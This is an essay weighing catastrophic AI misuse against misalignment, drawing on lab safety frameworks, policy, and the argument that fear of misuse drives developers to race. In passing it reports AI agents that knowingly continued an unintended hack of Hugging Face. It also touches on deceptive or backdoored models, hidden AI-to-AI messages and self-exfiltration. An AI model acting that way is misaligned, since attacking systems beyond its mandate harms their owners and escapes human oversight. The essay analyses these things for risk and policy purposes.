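# How much weight AI misuse should get beside misalignment

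## What is being weighed: misuse, misalignment and a weight of zero

People who work on AI risk usually name misuse and misalignment as the two main dangers. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as a hacker getting a model to help attack a power grid. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its designers or users did not intend. Some think catastrophic misuse deserves little or no attention, either because misalignment is a much bigger danger or because attention to misuse makes misalignment worse. Others think misuse is likely enough and bad enough to deserve weight, and some add that better-aligned AI could increase it.

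The disagreement matters in practice when someone has to divide money. Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars a year for AI safety and two kinds of applicant. Some build misuse safeguards: filters that catch requests for help with a pathogen, checks on who may use the most capable models, and tests of whether a determined user can get around both. The others do alignment research, studying how to train a system so that it tries to do what its makers want, and how to tell whether the training worked. The foundation could split the money evenly, split it 80 to 20, or give misuse nothing. "Zero weight" means that misuse gets no share of attention or resources.

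AI laboratories also choose which risks to leave out of their plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that match the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They name four areas of risk but work only on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes, where the AI causes harm without realising it, because they judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely and think ordinary testing can reduce it further. They also leave out structural risks, which arise from the interplay of many people, firms and AI systems, because a developer can do less about them, though they expect some of their technical work to help. It is therefore not strange for a plan to leave out a risk, but anyone who wants to leave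 out misuse should give reasons of the same kind.

### Where the definitions pinch

The DeepMind plan defines misuse as a user instructing the system to do harm "against the intent of the developer". That suits a company guarding its product against customers, but it leaves out misuse by the company itself. A chief executive who orders the firm's own model to help overthrow a government is hardly acting against the developer's intent. The broader definition above is the better one to weigh because it includes this case, which may be among the worst.

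Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that writers use "misalignment" in two senses. In one, a system is misaligned if its behaviour or objectives depart from a target that somebody specified. In the other, it is misaligned if what it does turns out harmful. Under the second sense, a model that obediently helped a terrorist would count as misaligned, so misuse would no longer be a separate category and the dispute would be settled by definition. The first sense keeps misuse and misalignment separate. Großmann's example is the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, labelled it a "misalignment incident". The agents recognised that the attack was unintended and carried on, one of them noting that its peers were doing it. Under the first sense, the label would fit even if the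 attack had done no damage.

People concerned with misalignment most fear AI takeover, in which misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) restate the usual argument for why it might happen. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system able to dominate humanity, with goals that differ from ours, would have a reason to do so. They find the argument credible but acknowledge that nobody has yet established it.

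A would-be dictator might build an AI to seize the world for him, fail to align it, and lose the world to the AI. Rob Bensinger discussed this case in the comments on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Bensinger classes it as an accident because the dictator's wishes made no difference to what happened. This is a sensible counting rule, and it puts the outcome under misalignment even though the motive was misuse.

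### Two kinds of misuse

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the word "misuse" covers two threats that need separate treatment.

In one of them, weak actors gain the power to do mass harm. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon beyond its own skill. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made a serious attempt at such weapons and failed, and the worry is that a similar group with a capable model might succeed. Shlegeris says that extra power for attackers is only a huge problem where AI does not strengthen defenders to a similar degree. The remedies act on the model and its users. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests even when the prompting is clever, or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

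The other threat is power concentration, in which an already powerful group uses AI to escape the checks on it. A head of government might stage a coup from within and install a permanent dictatorship, or the head of an AI company might try to rule outright. Training a model to refuse helps much less here, because these people control the training. Protecting the model from theft does not stop them either, because they already control it. Shlegeris instead suggests transparency, which makes it harder for a small conspiracy to go unnoticed, and security against a company's own insiders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds audits for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions in a model to serve one person), access to the most advanced systems for several stakeholders, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

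The two sets of remedies overlap a little. If a chief executive wants AI help with a takeover and the company's ordinary model reliably refuses, he needs a version without the refusals, and the company can put that version behind a process that involves other people. Robust refusals therefore give internal checks a chance to stop him, but they do nothing about a government that uses AI to watch its dissidents more closely.

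Others besides Shlegeris now make this division. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate concerns beside "autonomy risks", as Gizmodo reported in *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. The foundation with ten million dollars therefore has at least three budget lines to consider. Its applicants' misuse safeguards protect mostly against weak actors, as do most of the misuse measures in the DeepMind plan. If the foundation decides that such safeguards are a poor use of its money, it still has to decide whether to fund work on preventing coups.

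### Four ways to say that misuse does not matter

"Misuse does not matter" can stand for at least four different claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched. A little notation keeps them apart. Let $p$ be the probability of a misuse catastrophe and $s$ its severity. Let $r$ be the fraction of that probability which one more unit of effort removes, and $h$ any expected loss that the same effort adds by making misalignment worse. The unit of effort is then worth

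$$r \times p \times s - h$$

and a funder should give misuse nothing if this stays below what the same unit achieves in alignment research, all the way to the end of the budget.

Someone who calls misuse improbable is saying that $p$ is small. Krueger's post contains one reason to think so, which is that almost nobody wants to destroy the world. This is a fair point about deliberate extinction, but it applies much less to an attacker who wants a terrible pandemic without wanting extinction, or to a dictator who wants to rule the world. Evidence on $p$ would include measurements of uplift (how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had), the record of past attempts and what stopped them, and forecasts from people with a track record. The meaning of a quoted figure also depends on its conditions. Bensinger calls the risk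 of global totalitarianism "small but non-negligible if we solve the alignment problem", which covers only some of the futures a funder has to consider.

Someone can accept all of that and still think misuse is mild compared with extinction, which would make $s$ comparatively small. When a commenter described misuse as operators doing "unsavory things" with AI that obeys them, Krueger replied that such things should be carefully distinguished from human extinction, and that attention should generally stay on extinction. His reasons were partly political, since talk of unsavoury uses easily becomes partisan and makes coordination harder. Whether misuse is mild by comparison depends partly on facts, such as how many people an engineered pandemic could kill and whether civilisation would recover. The rest depends on values, above all how much a lost future counts compared with deaths now, and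 whether a permanent dictatorship loses that future too.

Another claim concerns $r$. Further effort on misuse may achieve little even if misuse is likely and terrible. *Alignment is not all you need* sets out a view of this kind, in which the methods that stop bioterrorists today can handle most misuse, better security for critical infrastructure can handle much of the rest, and AI will help with both, whereas people have worked on misalignment for years without being sure how to solve it. Relevant evidence includes tests of safeguards against determined attackers, the money and staff already devoted to the problem, and the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's filters. But if nobody knows how to solve misalignment, that is a reason both to think it dangerous and to suspect that the next dollar spent on it would achieve little. If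 the two catastrophes are equally severe and a misuse catastrophe is a tenth as likely as takeover, a dollar spent on misuse does as much good if it removes ten times as large a fraction of the risk.

The last claim, which concerns $h$, is that effort on misuse makes misalignment worse. The best-known version is about racing. *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (simeon_c, 2023) argues that a developer who mainly fears misuse, and who thinks itself the most trustworthy contender, has a reason to get to AGI first. One could test this by checking whether laboratories and governments really do speed up for that reason, and whether the work a funder would pay for increases the fear of misuse at all.

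The claim about $h$ could also justify a stronger conclusion than the others. If $h$ is larger than everything the effort achieves, even a funder with money to spare should not fund work on misuse, whereas a merely small $p$, $s$ or $r$ makes misuse a lower priority that a funder with enough money should still reach eventually.

### Does the distinction survive AI agents?

All of this assumes that misuse and misalignment are different. Richard Ngo, in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction. People use today's AI systems as tools. Once the systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own, and what follows will look much the same as if the AI had started it. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that threats should be divided by their first step.

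He supports this with technical parallels. Monitoring what users ask for and monitoring what an AI does require much of the same infrastructure. Detecting a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well until it switches to a different policy, is nearly the same problem as detecting a backdoor somebody has planted in a model, because in both cases some set of inputs triggers a radical change. AIs that pass each other hidden messages pose a problem close to jailbreaking, where a person finds an input that makes a model misbehave.

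Ngo thinks that for governance, the size of the actor matters more than whether it is human or AI. He says military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. Someone worried about terrorists will want to keep models closed, while someone worried about states might want them open, since states will have AI regardless and openness helps defenders. Misalignment also varies in scale, so a rogue system on one server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one running throughout a major military. He suggests the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and says people usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

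An earlier case, from Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), is hard to classify. Bob can buy an AI strategist that will rescue his business. He suspects that if everybody does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. When the AIs eventually devote all the resources in the universe to thriving 21st-century businesses, Bob has knowingly chosen the outcome, the AIs have achieved their goals, and for the lawmakers who left the decision to people like Bob, the outcome is an accident.

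If Ngo is right that misuse and misalignment are a single problem, giving misuse a weight of zero makes little sense. But there is a fairly strong reply to him. Shah and colleagues divide the areas by which actor has bad intent because the mitigations differ. Against a malicious user, a developer restricts access, vets customers and trains the model to refuse. Against a malicious model, the developer needs better oversight during training, and afterwards treats the model as an untrusted insider. Both cases call for monitoring and access control, so Ngo has a point about shared infrastructure, but the other measures do not transfer. Vetting customers will not fix a model with goals of its own, and a model that faithfully does what its user wants is no protection if the user wants a pathogen. Shah and colleagues admit that the areas overlap. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help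 it copy itself out of the laboratory, and they would then apply both sets of measures.

Misuse and misalignment also differ in who is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts the harms that AI agents start by the operator's intent. A company whose agent starts harassing customers after being told to reduce cancellations has made a different kind of error from someone who tells an agent to harass people. Ordinary people make a similar distinction. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74. These are intuitions about one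 short story and can't show who ought to be blamed, but they did depend on who chose the hacking, which is the first step that Ngo would play down.

Ngo's small and large coalitions resemble Shlegeris's weak and powerful actors, and that part of Ngo's proposal still holds after the reply. It makes sense to track both the size of the actor and the source of the bad intent, because each changes what a funder should pay for.

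### Risks that fit neither class

Some AI risks involve neither misuse nor misalignment. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls for a "structural perspective" on these and gives the example of European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped bring on the war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The categories of misuse and accident focus attention on a single agent whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm, but changing one agent's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk.

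The structural share of the total risk is in dispute. Krueger attributes the large majority of existential risk from AI to structural causes and compares it to climate change, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everybody for a large gain to themselves. Großmann argues that systems which are each aligned can still form harmful collectives, so aligning every model would not remove the danger. A forecaster's probability of catastrophe from AI may include these structural routes, so subtracting the part due to misalignment does not leave the part due to misuse.

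## Is misuse in fact being dismissed?

Part of the worry about misuse is the factual claim that people who work on AI risk ignore it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are natural people to check first. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everybody, and someone who believes that might well dismiss the threat of terrorists misusing AI.

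On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* responds to people who think that anyone afraid of superintelligence should talk in public about something easier to accept, such as job losses or terrorists who get help from ChatGPT. Soares thinks listeners notice when an argument isn't the speaker's real one, and that there may be no time to persuade people gradually. He also thinks the remedies differ, so a government that dealt with AI-assisted bioterrorism would still have done little about superintelligence. But he calls bioterrorism and job loss "real issues in their own right". His advice is about which danger to raise with politicians, and it is part of a wider disagreement over tactics that Scott Alexander describes in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Incrementalists want a moderate tone that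 keeps academia, industry and government willing to talk, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of hedged messages and might respond to a blunt one.

A companion page, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, comes closer to giving misuse no weight. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its builder wants. If so, the probability that a dictator could use one to rule the world is close to zero, since it wouldn't obey him either. Some forum writers agree, and say they can't see how a superintelligence could exist alongside a human who controls it. Others respond that a politician could get an excellent plan for becoming world leader from a system that only gives advice, and carry it out himself. The doubters reply that a system able to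 give advice that good would already be superintelligent and very hard to control. Whoever is right, the argument applies only to superintelligence, not to a cult that gets help with a virus from a much weaker model or a president who uses such models to watch his opponents.

MIRI's governance researchers count misuse as a separate catastrophe. Their *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* names four outcomes that any system of governance has to avoid: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarianism or some other lock-in of bad values. The researchers judge four possible government policies by how well each avoids these outcomes. They fault light regulation partly because open release of highly capable models would "dramatically increase the risk of misuse by bad actors", and because AI-assisted bioweapons are easier to make than to defend against. They still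 treat loss of control as the most important of the four outcomes.

They favour an international "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects, probably followed by a long halt to frontier development. They expect the monitoring this requires to deal with malicious users as well. A funder who accepts this argument could count misuse among the reasons for the policy but set aside no money for misuse safeguards, and their budget would look the same as if they had dismissed misuse. If governments never agree to a halt, the plan would not protect anyone from the cult with the virus.

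Less prominent writers on the misalignment side say much the same. LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI takeover for years, has a page for newcomers titled *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*. The page says that misuse is a problem with every powerful technology, and that advanced AI will go well only if people both stop bad actors from misusing it and solve alignment. It says it focuses on superintelligence because the dangers are imminent and of the greatest importance. It adds that several researchers who work mainly on misalignment regard AI-enabled surveillance as one of the most salient risks from near-term AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, has speculated that language models could become persuasion tools that help authoritarian regimes more than others.

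None of these people says misuse should get zero weight. They rank it below misalignment, sometimes far below, and a critic who claims they give it no weight is arguing against a weaker position than the one they hold.

### The complaint that misalignment gets too much

Critics on the other side say that misalignment has received more than its share of attention. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post from before the release of GPT-4, uses image generators as its first example. OpenAI stopped users of its DALL-E system from making pictures of famous people or pornography. When Stable Diffusion, a similar system that anyone could run, came out, people promptly made both, including pornography of famous people. The post predicts that more capable systems will spread the same way, from a research group to everybody. It argues that somebody will use a system slightly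 short of AGI, which it calls "AGI-1", to do harm, and that humanity must survive this before it can face a misaligned AGI.

The post was aimed at the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, which had put at 15 percent the chance that humanity would go extinct or lose much of its future through loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The author says this figure quietly assumes that humanity has already got past deliberate harm, and that without the assumption it falls "well below 5%". One can work out what that requires. If $q$ is the probability that the alignment problem arrives in the form the Future Fund had in mind, then

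$$0.15 \times q < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so the author must think it less likely than not, by two to one, that things get that far. The post reaches this by adding up quite different possibilities. Misuse might destroy us first, the effort to prevent misuse might solve much of alignment along the way, or misuse might prove so hard to prevent that governments restrict AI research, as they did with nuclear and biological weapons. Only the first is a reason to think misuse is the greater killer, and the author doesn't estimate any of them separately.

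A commenter objected that misuse of a system short of superintelligence would prevent us from facing the control problem only if the misuse were itself an existential catastrophe, which the commenter doubted. The author gave the example of someone who tells every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and said this order would surely produce dangerous behaviour sooner than an innocent one. The commenter thought it would be only slightly sooner. I don't think the author has a good reply to this, but it doesn't refute the post's weaker claim that misuse will come first and so people should work on it first. By the end of the exchange, the author says that alignment matters and that "alignment-first is the wrong order".

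The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related complaint in his newspaper column *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). He asks the reader to suppose that AGI arrives in, say, 2040, and that AI systems act only on human orders until then. By 2039 they would already be very capable, and the company or government that controlled them could use them to destroy democracy, despite any safeguards in the models. Even a company with no such aim could damage democracy by making its shareholders rich enough. Acemoglu therefore wants stronger institutions to rein in technology companies, and more democratic pressure on the governments that control AI. He suspects that talk of superintelligence gets so much attention partly because the hype attracts investors.

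Acemoglu stipulates that if systems start to act for themselves before AGI, his date moves to that day, so humans are by definition in sole control the year before. After the attack on Hugging Face, the period of sole human control may already be over. But his point about who controls the companies doesn't depend on that period, since an executive can abuse a system that also misbehaves occasionally. He fears power concentration and says little about terrorists.

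Other critics think misalignment gets too much attention, but for differing reasons. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, calls mass death from the misuse of AI short of superintelligence a real possibility, and objects to steering public debate towards extinction by a rogue system, which it regards as hypothetical. Michael Nielsen takes extinction more seriously. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the system itself escapes control. He also thinks the emphasis on rogue AI leads many people, who find it implausible, to wrongly dismiss existential risk from AI altogether.

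Some people with no wish to play down misalignment agree with the critics that the literature on existential risk concentrates on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) opens by saying that discussion of existential risk from AI has largely focused on alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that both leading AI companies and academic AI safety researchers see alignment as a leading approach to making AI safe. These are informed impressions, and neither source counted papers. The Center also counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse, so part of what it finds neglected is carelessness rather than intentional harm. Still, I see no reason to doubt these impressions where they concern writing about extinction.

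### What the companies put on their lists

The companies' own safety documents, by contrast, cover misuse extensively. OpenAI has published several lists of the severe risks it prepares for, and misuse makes up most of each one.

| OpenAI document | Risks named | Mainly misuse |
|---|---|---|
| First *Preparedness Framework* (2023) | cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | 3 of 4 |
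| *Preparedness Framework*, second version (2025) | biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | 2 of 3 |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | 3 of 4 |

The count slightly overstates the attention given to misuse, because a cyber category covers what a model can do, whether a person or the model itself decides to do it. No malicious customer ordered the attack on Hugging Face, for example. If cybersecurity counts as a shared risk, the categories that are mainly about misuse fall to two of four, one of three and two of four. Even then, each document has at least as many entries for misuse as for loss of control. OpenAI clearly hasn't dismissed misuse, though a list of categories doesn't show how much effort goes into each. A company might have three small teams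 on misuse and one very large one on alignment.

OpenAI dropped persuasion and model autonomy from the tracked categories in the second version of the framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Persuasion is mostly a misuse risk and autonomy mostly a risk of losing control, so the cuts affected both kinds of risk. OpenAI does include harmful manipulation in the somewhat longer list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how it meets its legal obligations.

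According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the framework covers a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Help with a pathogen fits these criteria well. A laboratory can give a model virology problems, compare its answers with those people produce without it, and track scores across models. Power concentration might be severe and irreversible, but it fits the criteria badly because no obvious test of a model would measure the chance of its owner staging a coup.

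None of the three lists has an entry for power concentration, though cyberattacks and manipulation would both help someone trying to seize power. A company may be reluctant to write a safety plan in which its own chief executive is the threat. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse also leaves out the developer. Amodei's January essay did name seizing power, but a chief executive's essay commits his company to less than a framework does.

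OpenAI's priorities may be moving towards misalignment. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and with a new model possibly at a critical level of cyber capability, the company said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also said it was strengthening monitoring throughout development, adding alignment and security safeguards earlier, and spending more computing power on understanding how its systems reason and act. Much of this deals with what a model might do on its own. If the new framework has the same emphasis, OpenAI's list could give misalignment more weight, though monitoring a model for its own bad behaviour will often catch bad users too.

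### Policy, where the complaint runs the other way

The US government has tended to put misuse first. The US AI Safety Institute titled its draft guidance for developers of powerful general models *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. MIRI's Technical Governance Team lists it among the drafts it has commented on. In 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary government access to advanced models before their release. The technology news publisher TechTarget attributes the order mainly to worries about cybersecurity, misuse and national security, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed.

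The same article, prompted by a survey of 272 AI experts, contains the opposite complaint, that governments attend quickly to cyberattacks and weapons but leave fairness, transparency, accountability, effects on jobs and concentration of power for later. The reason given is that security threats fit existing institutions. An official can identify a cyberattack and knows which agency should respond, whereas a slow change in who holds economic power has no single point of failure and no agency clearly responsible for it. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, whose company Trustible sells an AI governance platform, gives the example of a model that resists every attempt to jailbreak it or extract its data. An employer could still upload CVs and ask it whom to hire, which might be unlawful even though the model is secure.

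The evidence for this complaint is one executive order and the opinions of people in the industry, several of whom sell governance or compliance services and would gain from broader rules. The explanation is still plausible. OpenAI's criteria have a similar effect inside a company, where a danger that people can measure and assign to someone gets on the list first.

Soares makes a similar complaint from a very different position. For years he has watched friends in policy circles "shop around problems like ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorists", and as far as he can tell, this has produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. He recalls dinners at which people concerned about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and a sitting elected official replied that he had much more urgent fears, that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent within three years and wipe everyone out. Soares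 takes this to show that there is no need to raise terrorism first. It also shows that his own allies raised misuse when they wanted a politician's attention.

People who worry about hiring and people who worry about extinction both think policymakers hear plenty about terrorists and hackers. Since the two groups agree on little else, this is fairly good evidence that misuse is getting attention. But the attention may not have made anyone safer, because the executive order leaves companies free to decline, and a government can talk about bioterrorism constantly while doing little to prevent it.

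It is also unclear how much the attention to misuse takes away from other risks. Soares grants that the issues overlap somewhat and that people could use this overlap to build support for work on superintelligence. For example, MIRI's researchers recommend its off switch both to people who mainly fear extinction and to people who mainly fear terrorism or geopolitical instability.

### Money and people

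How money or staff are divided between misuse and misalignment would be better evidence than lists and speeches, which take little commitment. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* asserts that investment in AI safety is "dramatically weighted towards alignment" and gives no figures. The claim may well have been true when the post appeared, but the post's argument that funders should change course depends on it, and a funder would want to see the figures.

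Spending on misuse is hard to add up because some of the work fits under more than one heading. A team that builds a monitor to catch dangerous requests may use the same monitor to catch a model misbehaving, so its salaries could count towards either misuse or misalignment. Research on jailbreaks protects against malicious users, but some of the researchers are mainly interested in whether training can make a model behave reliably at all. Grants for vaccines or for screening DNA orders would reduce the harm from AI-assisted bioterrorism, but they would normally be listed under biosecurity, not AI. The same set of grants could make misuse look badly neglected or rather well funded, depending on how they are classified.

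80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, publishes a list of the world's most pressing problems that gives misuse more weight than its headings suggest. Loss of control is a core problem on the list, while "catastrophic AI misuse" is only an emerging priority, alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds. But extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, the two misuse outcomes that people fear most, are also core problems. Engineered pandemics don't have to involve AI, so that entry isn't purely about AI misuse, but a biologist who follows the advice will still be working on the danger.

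News about staff should be read with similar care. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*, The Next Web). Even if the report is right, it isn't evidence that OpenAI has turned away from misuse in particular, because the team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models in general. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers self-improving AI as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

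The charge that misuse is dismissed is therefore most accurate for writing on extinction and superintelligence, where misuse regularly comes second and sometimes gets only a paragraph, though it is seldom ignored entirely. The charge is wrong about OpenAI's published risk categories and recent US federal policy, where pathogens and cyberattacks are near the top. The evidence on power concentration is mixed. Acemoglu, Amodei and 80,000 Hours take it seriously, but it is on none of OpenAI's lists, and TechTarget puts it among the issues that governments leave for later. A foundation that responds to claims of neglect by funding another filter on virology questions may be adding money to the part of misuse that companies and governments already watch most closely.

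## Does worrying about misuse make misalignment more likely?

Even if misuse gets too little attention, giving it more would be a mistake if the extra attention made AI takeover likelier. Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, made the best-known case for this worry in 2023. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever controls the first AGI will have unprecedented power over everybody else.
2. A developer fears what its rivals would do with that power.
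3. The developer thinks it is more trustworthy than those rivals.
4. It should therefore race to build AGI before they do.
5. Racing leaves less time to solve alignment, so the fear of misuse ends up making a misalignment catastrophe more likely.

Campos argues that haste is bad for alignment because a hurried developer fixes problems in the easiest way that works, has no time to find out what is going on inside its models, and tests them less carefully for deception. He thinks haste does less damage when it comes to misuse, because a developer can limit misuse by restricting access, but that won't stop a model from having the wrong goals.

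None of this says that misuse is unlikely. The post takes no position on which risk is greater. When a commenter asked, Campos said he personally worried more about accidents, but that misuse would become a major worry again once somebody had built an aligned AGI. He also grants that, apart from speed, most measures serve against both dangers. His examples are audits, licensing, keeping models closed, governing computing power and making models resist jailbreaks. (Alignment techniques that also help misusers may be an exception, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *The AGI alignment tradeoff*, examine.)

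So the argument hardly applies to the foundation with ten million dollars. Its applicants want to build filters and check customers' identities, and funding a virology filter doesn't lead anyone to start a race to AGI. The argument does apply to developers choosing a strategy and to advocates who tell governments what to fear.

### Fear is not enough without self-confidence

A developer that feared everybody's misuse equally, including its own, would have no reason to want to win. Some rough numbers from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on Campos's post, show how the two beliefs combine. Christiano suggested that a developer might reasonably think that going faster adds 0.03 percent to the risk of doom for every 1 percent it adds to the developer's share of the future. Let $d$ be the fraction of the future's value that the developer expects to be lost if a rival controls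 it instead. Racing then looks worthwhile if

$$0.01 \times d > 0.0003 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d > 0.03$$

A founder who thinks a rival's future would be just 3 percent worse than his own would race. If he trusts himself and the rival equally, whether a lot or a little, $d$ is zero and he wouldn't race. The numbers are only illustrative, but most founders could easily believe the difference is at least 3 percent.

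If five companies each believe they are the most trustworthy, at least four are mistaken. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes this kind of self-trust at Anthropic. He believes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere, and more so than Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk, but says that Amodei's safety proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and argues that evaluators who work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and is paying it $1 billion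 over five years.

This shows why being the best of the contenders isn't enough to make a developer safe to trust with the power in question. It doesn't show that Anthropic is less trustworthy than its rivals, and Karpf more or less concedes that it isn't. The remedy for this part of the problem is for developers to worry more about their own potential misuse. A developer that took power concentration seriously would count its own executives among the possible misusers, and $d$ would shrink.

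Fear of misalignment could also lead a company to race. If it thought its rivals were decent people but careless engineers, it might hurry to build an aligned system before they built a misaligned one. So if the danger of racing were a reason to stop talking about misuse, it would also be a reason to stop talking about misalignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He writes that the "Race to the Top" means showing by example that responsible practices are possible. He admits that the example works better when the company setting it is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

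### Terrorists are a poor reason to race

Campos tried to extend the argument to weak actors. If a weak AGI is widely available and helps people make bioweapons, there may be a period when anyone can kill everyone and no AI is yet strong enough to prevent it. A developer that considers itself responsible might hurry to build a defensive system first. Because jailbreaks are hard to prevent, it might build that system in private and release only what it needs to cover its costs.

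The point about defence has some merit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners only. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that Firefox then fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. But the defenders gained because they had the model before the attackers did. A developer moving at a slower pace can also give them that head start, provided nobody less careful builds a comparable model first.

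Faster American AI progress may help attackers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and says that most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free, though Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep the best ones back. Chinese progress also depends partly on copying American progress. If American companies go faster, a terrorist may be able to download a comparable model sooner and strip out its safeguards. Someone who mainly feared terrorists would have at least as much reason to want frontier AI development to slow down.

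Companies racing in private could still cause harm with models they haven't released. After Amodei's call for a slowdown, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would keep the capabilities away from criminals, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, had made a similar objection to an earlier Amodei essay, arguing that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment.

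The argument is therefore at its strongest about rival controllers, meaning companies and states that might get AGI first.

### Do developers and governments reason this way?

Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. Authoritarian rule has always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and powerful AI may remove that limit. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic concludes that democracies must lead in AI, ideally by 12 to 24 months. This closely follows Campos's reasoning, except that Anthropic is confident in a political system as well as in itself.

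The recommendations are less race-like than the reasoning behind them. Anthropic mostly wants tighter controls on chip exports, a stop to "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and faster adoption of AI in democracies. In Anthropic's testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) likewise called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Slowing a rival doesn't take time away from one's own alignment research. But besides export controls, the Wall Street Journal opinion piece *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) also asked for "proactive development efforts", which do mean moving quickly.

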